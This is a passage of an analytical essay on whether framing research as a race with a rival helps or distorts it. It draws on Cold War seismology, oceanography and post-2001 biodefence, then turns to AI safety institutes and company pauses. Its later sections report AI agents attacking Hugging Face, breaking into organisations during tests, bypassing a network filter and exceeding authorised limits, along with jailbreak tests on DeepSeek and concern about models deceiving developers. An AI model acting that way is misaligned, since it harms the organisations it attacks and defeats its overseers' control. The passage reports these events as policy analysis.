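- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
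- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Both sides started from the same American explosions, but the Soviet scientists left out the smaller ones and recalculated some of the magnitudes. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller tests. At 1 kiloton, the Soviet formula gives a magnitude 0.55 higher. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, so the lower American magnitude means about three and a half times as many earthquakes that monitors could confuse with the test. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year, while the Soviet scientists first estimated 7,400 and finally 3,000.

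The Americans also worried that a country could hide a test by setting off its bomb in a huge underground cavity. Scientists at RAND had calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which might hide a test 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and the meeting ended without agreement.

### What Vela Uniform paid for

The United States would sign a test ban only if an effective system could police it, according to *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, an account from the time. The Pentagon agency now called DARPA managed Vela Uniform, the research programme meant to make such a system possible. Barth reports that in the early 1960s the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology by a factor of more than 30, which turned a small academic subject into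 a large enterprise.

Part of the money paid for identical seismographs at stations around the world. Stations had previously used different instruments, which made their recordings hard to compare. The United States installed the first standard set under Vela in 1961 and had installed 52 by the following year, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. The network grew to about 120 stations in some 60 countries. American officials presented it to the host countries as a contribution to basic seismology, without telling them its full surveillance purpose. But they copied the recordings onto film and sold the copies cheaply to any scientist who wanted them.

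This also made the network very useful for research unrelated to bombs. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used its recordings to work out which way the sea floor slipped during earthquakes along the mid-ocean ridges. He checked whether the first movement recorded at each station was a push or a pull, which also helps to identify an explosion. The direction of slip matched the geologist Tuzo Wilson's prediction of what would happen if new sea floor was spreading away from the ridges. Maps of the earthquakes recorded by the network also showed that most of them lay in narrow belts, which geologists now recognise as the edges of moving plates.

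Vela also paid for tests of the cavity theory. In 1964 American scientists exploded a 5-kiloton bomb in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later set off a much smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. Hiding a test this way was possible but harder than the theory had suggested, at least in salt.

Diplomats were slow to use the results. The partial test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers then carried out more than a thousand of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. The Seismological Society of America, which has an interest in the field's funding, says Pentagon research provided the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations. Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. The international monitoring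 network built for that treaty detected North Korea's first test in 2006, though the yield was probably less than a kiloton.

Funding for seismology also lasted. American physics departments had shrunk sharply after 1971, when alarm about Soviet scientists faded. But the government still needed to monitor nuclear tests after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it kept funding the seismology research programme, which it moved to the Department of Energy in 1994.

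### Did the sponsors steer the findings?

At the 1959 meeting the scientists' technical positions divided entirely by nationality. Barth considers whether the two governments had told them what to find. The Americans' written instructions did not include stressing disagreement with the Soviet side, and he sees no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were poor enough that both sides could honestly believe their positions. Soviet scientists wanted to save the 1958 agreement, while the Americans distrusted Moscow and wanted a system that would miss very little.

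Domestic politics mattered less than one might expect. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter of RAND, who opposed one, both defended the cavity theory. A shared fear of Soviet cheating may have led them to the same conclusion, or they may have thought the physics was right. The later explosions in Mississippi suggest they were right that a cavity would help a country cheat, but overestimated how much.

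Seismologists had a better chance to contradict their sponsor in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. Many American seismologists disagreed. The hard, cold rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal there. An analyst who assumed the two sites were alike could estimate a legal Soviet test at two or three times its actual size.

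Some of these critics had built their careers partly on Pentagon money, and they could check the government's claim against recordings from open stations. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The Politics of Verification* that the negotiations of those years changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also showed how people could misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia, was still lecturing on what happens when policymakers reject their experts' conclusions, according to a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026).

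There is therefore stronger evidence that the Pentagon chose what seismologists studied than that it chose what they concluded. It wanted to know about small, distant explosions, and seismologists learned a lot about them. It did not have the same control over their conclusions, some of which the administration of the 1980s seems to have disliked.

### The dispute over physics and oceanography

Historians disagree about whether military money changed what much larger fields studied. In 1987 Paul Forman argued that it had pushed American physics towards techniques and devices useful to the armed forces, and that physicists only imagined they were choosing their own problems. According to Forman's figures, repeated in lecture slides by Kaiser (2020) in *Cold War Classroom*, the military provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. In a book summarised in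 Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Stuart Leslie similarly argued that military priorities had led MIT and Stanford into research they would not otherwise have chosen.

Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics had flourished under this patronage. Particle physics, which had little military use, grew along with microelectronics, which had a great deal. He also doubted that physics had a natural course from which the armed forces could have diverted it. According to Berfrois, an online magazine, historians were still arguing sharply over Forman's word "distorting" nearly 25 years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

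Forman and Kevles may both be right, since the same money can strengthen a field and distort it. Physicists learned far more than they would have with the small budgets of the 1930s, but they might have learned more important things if a civilian agency had given them the same sums. Congress would probably not have given such an agency nearly as much.

Heyck and Kaiser (2010) say in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* that later historians found more variety than either side had allowed for, and that military money did not determine research results. For example, the armed forces paid for interviews with Soviet refugees, from which researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence that sponsors did not always get the answers they wanted, but weaker evidence against Forman, who mainly complained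 about which questions physicists asked.

*Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes's history of American oceanography, makes the strongest case for distortion. The US Navy needed to hide its submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid oceanographers to study the sea floor and how sound travels through water. Oreskes argues that they came to think of the ocean as something that sound and submarines pass through, and neglected the life in it. In the 1990s some of them proposed to measure global warming by sending loud sounds across the Pacific. They knew a great deal about how the sound would travel, but people worried about whales found that scientists knew very little about how it would affect the animals.

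Secrecy also did damage, because the Navy classified detailed measurements of ocean depth that geologists needed to understand the sea floor. In 1955 the survey ship *Pioneer* charted the waters off the American west coast for the Navy while towing an instrument that measured magnetism. The Navy kept the depth charts secret but allowed scientists to publish the magnetic map, and the stripes on it later became important evidence that the sea floor spreads.

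Defenders of the Navy have good reason to think it strengthened oceanography as a whole. They can point out that hardly anyone else would have paid for ships to cross the deep ocean, and many oceanographers remembered its research office as a generous sponsor that left them alone. But this doesn't address the complaint about whales, because the Navy had little reason to pay for research into whether its own sonar harmed them.

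### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Nobody can know how research in the 1950s would have gone with a different sponsor. But biodefence money arrived so suddenly after 2001 that scientists could at least count research grants before and after, though they soon disagreed about how to count them.

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. They were dated 11 September 2001 and included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect. Seven federal departments and agencies increased their spending on civilian biodefence from $414 million in the 2001 financial year to about $7.6 billion in 2005, according to a University of Pittsburgh estimate. The biodefence budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), grew nearly fortyfold, from $42 million to about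 $1.66 billion.

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to the NIH director from more than 750 microbiologists. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. The signatories called the programme a "misdirection" of NIH priorities and said it had drawn money and people away from research more valuable to public health. They compared the grants awarded in the five years to 2000 with those awarded since. The last column below adds a correction for the shorter second period.

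| Subject of grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change if the periods were equally long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs on the bioweapons priority list | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes outside biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Disease-causing microbes outside biodefence | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

All the signatories had reviewed applications for the NIH panels concerned or had received grants through them, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005). They knew the field well, but many stood to gain if the money moved back. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists then joined the criticism. They had less to gain, because the NIH pays for their research separately.

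NIAID rejected the letter's conclusions in a set of questions and answers, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It said the biodefence money was additional and that the government would otherwise have given it to another agency. The rest of NIAID's budget had grown by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005. Outside biodefence, the institute expected to support 3,280 research projects in 2005, up from 3,168 in 2000.

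NIAID also objected that the signatories had compared a period of five years with one of four and a third. The last column of the table corrects for this, which makes the falls smaller but does not remove them. NIAID's more serious objection was that the letter covered only four of the panels that reviewed grants in bacterial physiology, when the institute used 21 such panels in 2000 and 30 by 2004. Some of the apparent loss could have been work that moved to other panels.

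But NIAID did not publish how many grants all 30 panels had given to bacterial physiology outside biodefence, which would have settled the question. It showed that the total for bacterial physiology had risen after 2003, but that total seems to include biodefence. Its figures for everything outside biodefence include AIDS and many other subjects, so they could rise while basic bacteriology shrank. They also show that projects outside biodefence fell by about 200 between 2003 and 2005, while biodefence gained nearly 400. NIAID blamed inflation and a flatter budget for the fall. On these figures, both sides' claims could be largely true, although Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* describes them as opposites.

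American biodefence money did help public health. NIAID counted research on drug-resistant tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella partly as biodefence, and its spending on tuberculosis doubled between 2000 and 2004. The money also helped develop a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used against mpox, a related disease, when it spread around the world in 2022.

The threat was also real, since al-Qaeda had been trying to grow anthrax in Afghanistan in 2001. A Washington Post editorial called "An Acidic Message" criticised the protesting microbiologists for not taking officials' warnings about the group seriously enough, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005). That was a poor answer to their letter, because a country can face a real danger from anthrax and still spend too little on ordinary bacteria, which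 kill many more people.

### More laboratories, and a suspect in one of them

Level 3 laboratories are specially built to handle germs such as anthrax that can cause lethal infections through the air, and Level 4 laboratories to handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that both kinds had expanded rapidly. In 2007 GAO counted 15 Level 4 laboratories, including at least one still being planned, up from five before the attacks. By 2008 there were 1,362 registered Level 3 laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*.

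By the end of the decade more than 10,000 people had federal approval to work with the listed germs and toxins. The growth in that number is hard to measure because until 2002 the law regulated only the transfer of these agents, so a laboratory that already had some did not have to register or say who could use them.

In 2008 the FBI concluded that a biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland, and says that he acted alone. Genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores that he maintained. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each set of letters went out, and could not explain why. The department suggests that his motive was fear that the vaccine programme he had spent his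 career on would end. It says the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks.

Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no jury heard the case. He maintained his innocence until his death, according to *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011). Investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, another scientist from the same institute, but later cleared him.

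The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science behind the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the council's committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations. If the mailed spores did come from the flask, someone would have had to grow them from the spores in it. The committee did not examine the rest of the evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

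If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack that persuaded Congress to spend billions on biodefence came from inside an American biodefence laboratory. The expansion came after the attack, so it can't have caused it, but it gave thousands more people the kind of access that the FBI believed Ivins had used. If the FBI was wrong about him, the danger from insiders is less certain but remains, because the flask gave investigators good reason to look inside American laboratories.

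### What separated the two programmes

Four conditions help explain why the seismologists' programme turned out better: a clear protective goal, open data, independent review and research that added little to the danger. Two cases cannot show how much each condition mattered, and biology differs from seismology in many other ways.

Seismologists could measure their progress by how small an explosion they could identify and how often they mistook an earthquake for one. Biodefence scientists had no comparable measure. NIAID's list covered more than 50 organisms, and officials could always add another. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reports that more than seven years after the attacks, auditors could find no government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed. Each agency had built what it thought it needed and could pay for.

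Outsiders also find it harder to tell when biological research is meant for protection. A week before the 11 September 2001 attacks, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said they needed to understand what an enemy might use, which was reasonable, but a foreign government would have had trouble telling that work from preparations for an attack. False claims about secret American weapons had already helped the Soviet Union to justify Biopreparat.

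Openness was easier in seismology than in biology. The Air Force kept the data from some of its own stations secret, but outsiders could check official claims with data from the standard network. Earthquake recordings don't help anyone build a bomb, but publishing how a germ becomes more infectious might help someone make one. Biologists may therefore have good reasons to withhold some results, although fewer people can then find their mistakes. Those reasons don't apply to grant statistics, which NIAID could have published in enough detail to settle the argument with Ebright.

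The seismologists had tough reviewers in 1959, because Soviet scientists had every reason to look for errors. Their criticism was partisan, but it pointed to real uncertainties. Later, university seismologists reviewed the government's claims about Soviet tests. In biodefence, NIAID consulted outside experts about what to study, and panels of scientists judged individual grants, but nobody independent was responsible for reviewing the whole programme. When the microbiologists complained, NIAID judged the complaint itself, even though it was funding the research.

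The research on test detection did create some hazard, because Vela Uniform included seven nuclear explosions. But the seismographs were harmless, and adding more of them created no extra danger. Each new laboratory that handles anthrax, by contrast, adds a small chance of an accident or a theft. Better locks and training can reduce that chance but not remove it, so at some point another laboratory adds more danger than protection. GAO found in 2009 that no federal agency was working out the total risk, so nobody could say whether the country had passed that point. It asked the president's national security adviser to put someone in charge of finding out. In July 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped shipping its most dangerous samples after accidents with anthrax and bird flu. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that GAO was still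 calling for a national strategy at the time.

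## Would the framing strengthen or distort AI safety research?

Fear of a rival brought funding to seismologists and microbiologists. It could do the same for AI safety researchers, but many of them work for companies competing to build the technology they study. A company or government that fears a rival may fund more safety research but leave less time to act on the results.

Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win. Their models are mostly about caution rather than research. What government institutes and companies have studied and published is better evidence about research.

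### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
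4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can be fairly careful, as long as the laggard has nothing to gain by cutting corners. Under the equations, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%.

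The laggard could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, so winning would be worth just 0.4 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so its expected value is also 0.4 and it has no reason to cut safety.

A threat framing could raise enmity, e, between the teams. If both come to believe that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, e rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%, even though neither team has become more capable.

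It could also add risk by making the rival look closer. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues assume that what teams know is correct, so their model doesn't cover false reports of a close rival. But a leader who believed such a report and followed the same rule would accept an 80% risk when it could have won with a 20% risk.

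Enmity (e) in this model is relative to how bad a disaster would be. If people came to think a disaster would be twice as bad, but their view of the rival stayed the same, e would fall from 1 to 0.5. Warnings about a rival and warnings about AI itself therefore push the leader in opposite directions. This gives some support to people who would rather spread fear of AI than fear of China.

### What the teams know about each other

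Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams with different amounts of information. When neither of two teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (2e), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x ÷ (1 + e), again up to 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from their equations, when μ is 1.5.

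| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| Both teams' | 30% | 52% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability will take large risks if it is weak, hoping that its rival is weaker still. Knowing the rival's capability as well can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and on how much capabilities vary.

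This result alone is not enough to justify secrecy between governments. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, and the teams in their model cannot make agreements. The researchers also assume that a given precaution always slows a team by the same amount. Safety research can reduce that delay, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons for doing such research.

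*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20.

In their main illustration, which has high enmity, states that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk than states that know only their own when m is above about 6, and a smaller risk when it is below that. Knowing a rival's capabilities leads states to cut corners if they are close and to take fewer risks if they are far apart. Cutting corners is less tempting when m is low, because luck may decide the race anyway. Accurate information about a rival can therefore make a race safer, especially early on, when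 nobody knows which research will succeed.

This gives a threat framing another way to affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk by making people think the race is more decisive than it is. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state would instead raise enmity, because it is about what the loser would suffer.

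Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of dangerous ignorance, and plausibly suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the example supports their claim about false beliefs better than their claim about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them less safely.

A laggard's choices also depend on how hostile the competitors are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader avoids risky technology until it has caught up.

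### Whether people behave like the models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

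The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In exploratory analysis, the most reliable pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the stronger pattern holds for AI companies, news that a rival is skipping safety tests might do more harm than news that it is ahead. But players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one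 player's mistake could ruin everyone.

Theorists disagree about whether a shared danger restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a huge one does not. Competitors suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size does not affect their decision about whether to go first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest can favour a joint pause if countries consider a catastrophe worse than losing, though each may still be afraid to stop in case the other carries on.

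*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their AI is more capable than current safety knowledge can handle. They may race forever when the danger is low but can sustain a pause when it is high, and faster progress on safety makes a pause more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which credits what appears to be the same model to Fudenberg and Koh, adds that hidden capabilities make a pause harder to sustain. So although secrecy makes a single reckless race safer in the 2013 model, it could also wreck an agreement to slow down.

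In that model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race would leave researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability. If companies replaced their AI systems every three months instead of every year, researchers would have a quarter as long to study each generation while it was the most advanced. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would probably take money and people away from safety research. A defender of racing could answer that it also brings in more researchers and gives them better tools, but the models cannot settle whether it does.

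### The British institute after its renaming

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he said it would concentrate on risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

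Kyle also told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's main worry, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, was a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

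Kyle's list left out loss of control over AI, but the institute kept working on it. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That December it published a report on two years of tests, which covered whether models could copy themselves and whether they hid their abilities, as well as cyberattacks and biology. It also continued to study some social effects, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

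Britain is therefore a reasonable example of a government that adopted the language of security without abandoning research on accidents. It is weaker evidence about the effects of fearing a rival, because Kyle talked mainly about crime and public safety and did not present the change as part of a race with China.

### The American centre

In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. ARI, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

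Both descriptions fit part of the record. The centre still tests models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. But its remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the still newer name it acquired in 2026, now also covers:

- comparing American systems with those of "adversary" countries;
- looking for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
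- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology;
- ensuring American dominance of international standards.

A March slide from NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, lists the centre's five focus areas: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment is mainly about whether the systems themselves are safe to use.

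The race narrative had not yet brought the centre much money. The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan raised the total to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year to carry out its tasks.

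The British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That puts the British budget at nearly $90 million a year. The difference also showed in mid-2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their models. Both listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

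The framing may bring safety research more money. The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, and NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the reasons. A House bill would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million, but he cited the loss of control at OpenAI that July rather than anything China had done.

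| Topic | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stayed central | Stayed central |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Gained | Not named in the remit |
| Flaws in Chinese models | Not a named priority | Gained |
| Loss of control | Gained a research fund | Not named in the remit, though some related work continues |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Dropped | Not named in the remit |
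| National competitiveness | Not a named priority | Gained |

Fear of China is only one possible cause of the American changes. The new administration disliked regulation and distrusted at least one AI company. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its antipathy to Anthropic, the American company where he had worked.

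### What the centre published about Chinese models

Before the renaming, the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, the American centre's most prominent publications were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government claims.

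The tests on hijacking and harmful requests strengthened safety research because they measured hazards that matter to anyone who uses the model. The headline comparison between countries is less useful for understanding what causes those hazards. DeepSeek had put less effort into safeguards than its American competitors, but a company in any country could make the same choice. A more informative study would vary the training or safeguards of one model and measure what changed.

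By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified settings. The public has seen only a small part of this work.

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. But NIST later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after The Wall Street Journal reported the restrictions. So the halt was incomplete, and the known exception was an assessment of a rival's product. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Staff were also reporting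 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the same story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Companies' promises are closer to the race models, because a company that pauses gives up speed directly. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

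Anthropic's new condition resembles the leader's rule in the 2013 model, in which a team is only as careful as its lead allows. The argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American companies, so fear of China does not explain why it would feel unable to stop.

Both companies stopped some of their work within months. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside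 cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

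These pauses suggest that a company in a close race can stop, but they don't show that it would stop for long. Each company acted after an accident, limited the pause to some of its work and decided for itself when to resume. In the 2013 model, a disaster harms everyone equally. But a company whose agents break into another business also has to deal with angry victims and investigators, so it may pause out of self-interest.

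Fear of a foreign rival played no obvious part in these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic could see that their own safeguards had failed without knowing what Chinese laboratories were doing. A government could still make such pauses harder by treating each one as an advantage for China, much as opponents of AI regulation have treated safety rules.

### Secrecy and contact with Chinese researchers

The June halt came a week after Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid could help an attacker do the same. But that reason does not apply to some of what the centre used to publish,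 such as its methods or the number of models it had tested.

Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and helped the country stay ahead. So the race narrative does not always favour secrecy, though an argument like Budd's gives officials a stronger reason to publish flaws in Chinese models than in American ones.

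Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Even so, Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and researchers from both countries helped write the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared research priorities published in 2025. But China was not a founding member of the network of government safety institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024, and Chinese officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

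Open models partly make up for the lack of contact. American testers could examine DeepSeek's models because the company lets anyone download them, and Chinese researchers can study Meta's Llama in the same way. But researchers can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer handled an accident during training, or what the developer would do if a more capable model escaped its controls. They have to talk to one another to find that out.

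*The IAEA Solution* gives a leading country a reason to share some technical discoveries with a rival. In its model, the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. A country that forbids all technical exchange with its rival gives up that option. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a modest start, if the methods help each side find dangerous behaviour without showing it how to build a more capable model.

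### How strong each case is

The best argument that fear of a rival strengthens safety research is that defending against a rival and making AI safe require much of the same research. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a foreign network also tests whether it could break out of its own laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Research on hidden instructions protects users from criminals as well as from Chinese spies. Legislators who would never fund work on "alignment" may fund this research, and officials can give testers secret intelligence about real attackers. If Congress grants the full request for 2027, CAISI's regular budget will more than double.

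The overlap doesn't extend to failures that involve no enemy, such as a model deceiving its developers or many agents failing together in ways that no single agent does. An agency whose job is to compare countries has less reason to study such failures, especially when they would embarrass American companies. The best argument that the framing distorts research is that CAISI's remit grew to cover competition with China while its annual appropriation stayed at $10 million, and that it then stopped publishing most of its work.

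So far, distortion is easier to demonstrate in the American centre than in the British institute, which makes it doubtful that security language alone causes it. Britain spent more, kept loss of control on the agenda and continued to publish. Even in the United States, nobody has shown that renaming the centre left people knowing less about important hazards, since companies and universities do much of the research.

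### Measurements that would decide between them

The dispute over biodefence grants dragged on partly because the funding agency did not publish enough detail. The institutes could avoid a repeat by releasing some simple figures without revealing anything dangerous:

- the staff and computing time they spend on each hazard each year, including loss of control;
- the share of their evaluations that they publish, and how quickly, counted separately for American and Chinese models;
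- the number of serious flaws they find before a model's release, and how many of these the developer fixes.

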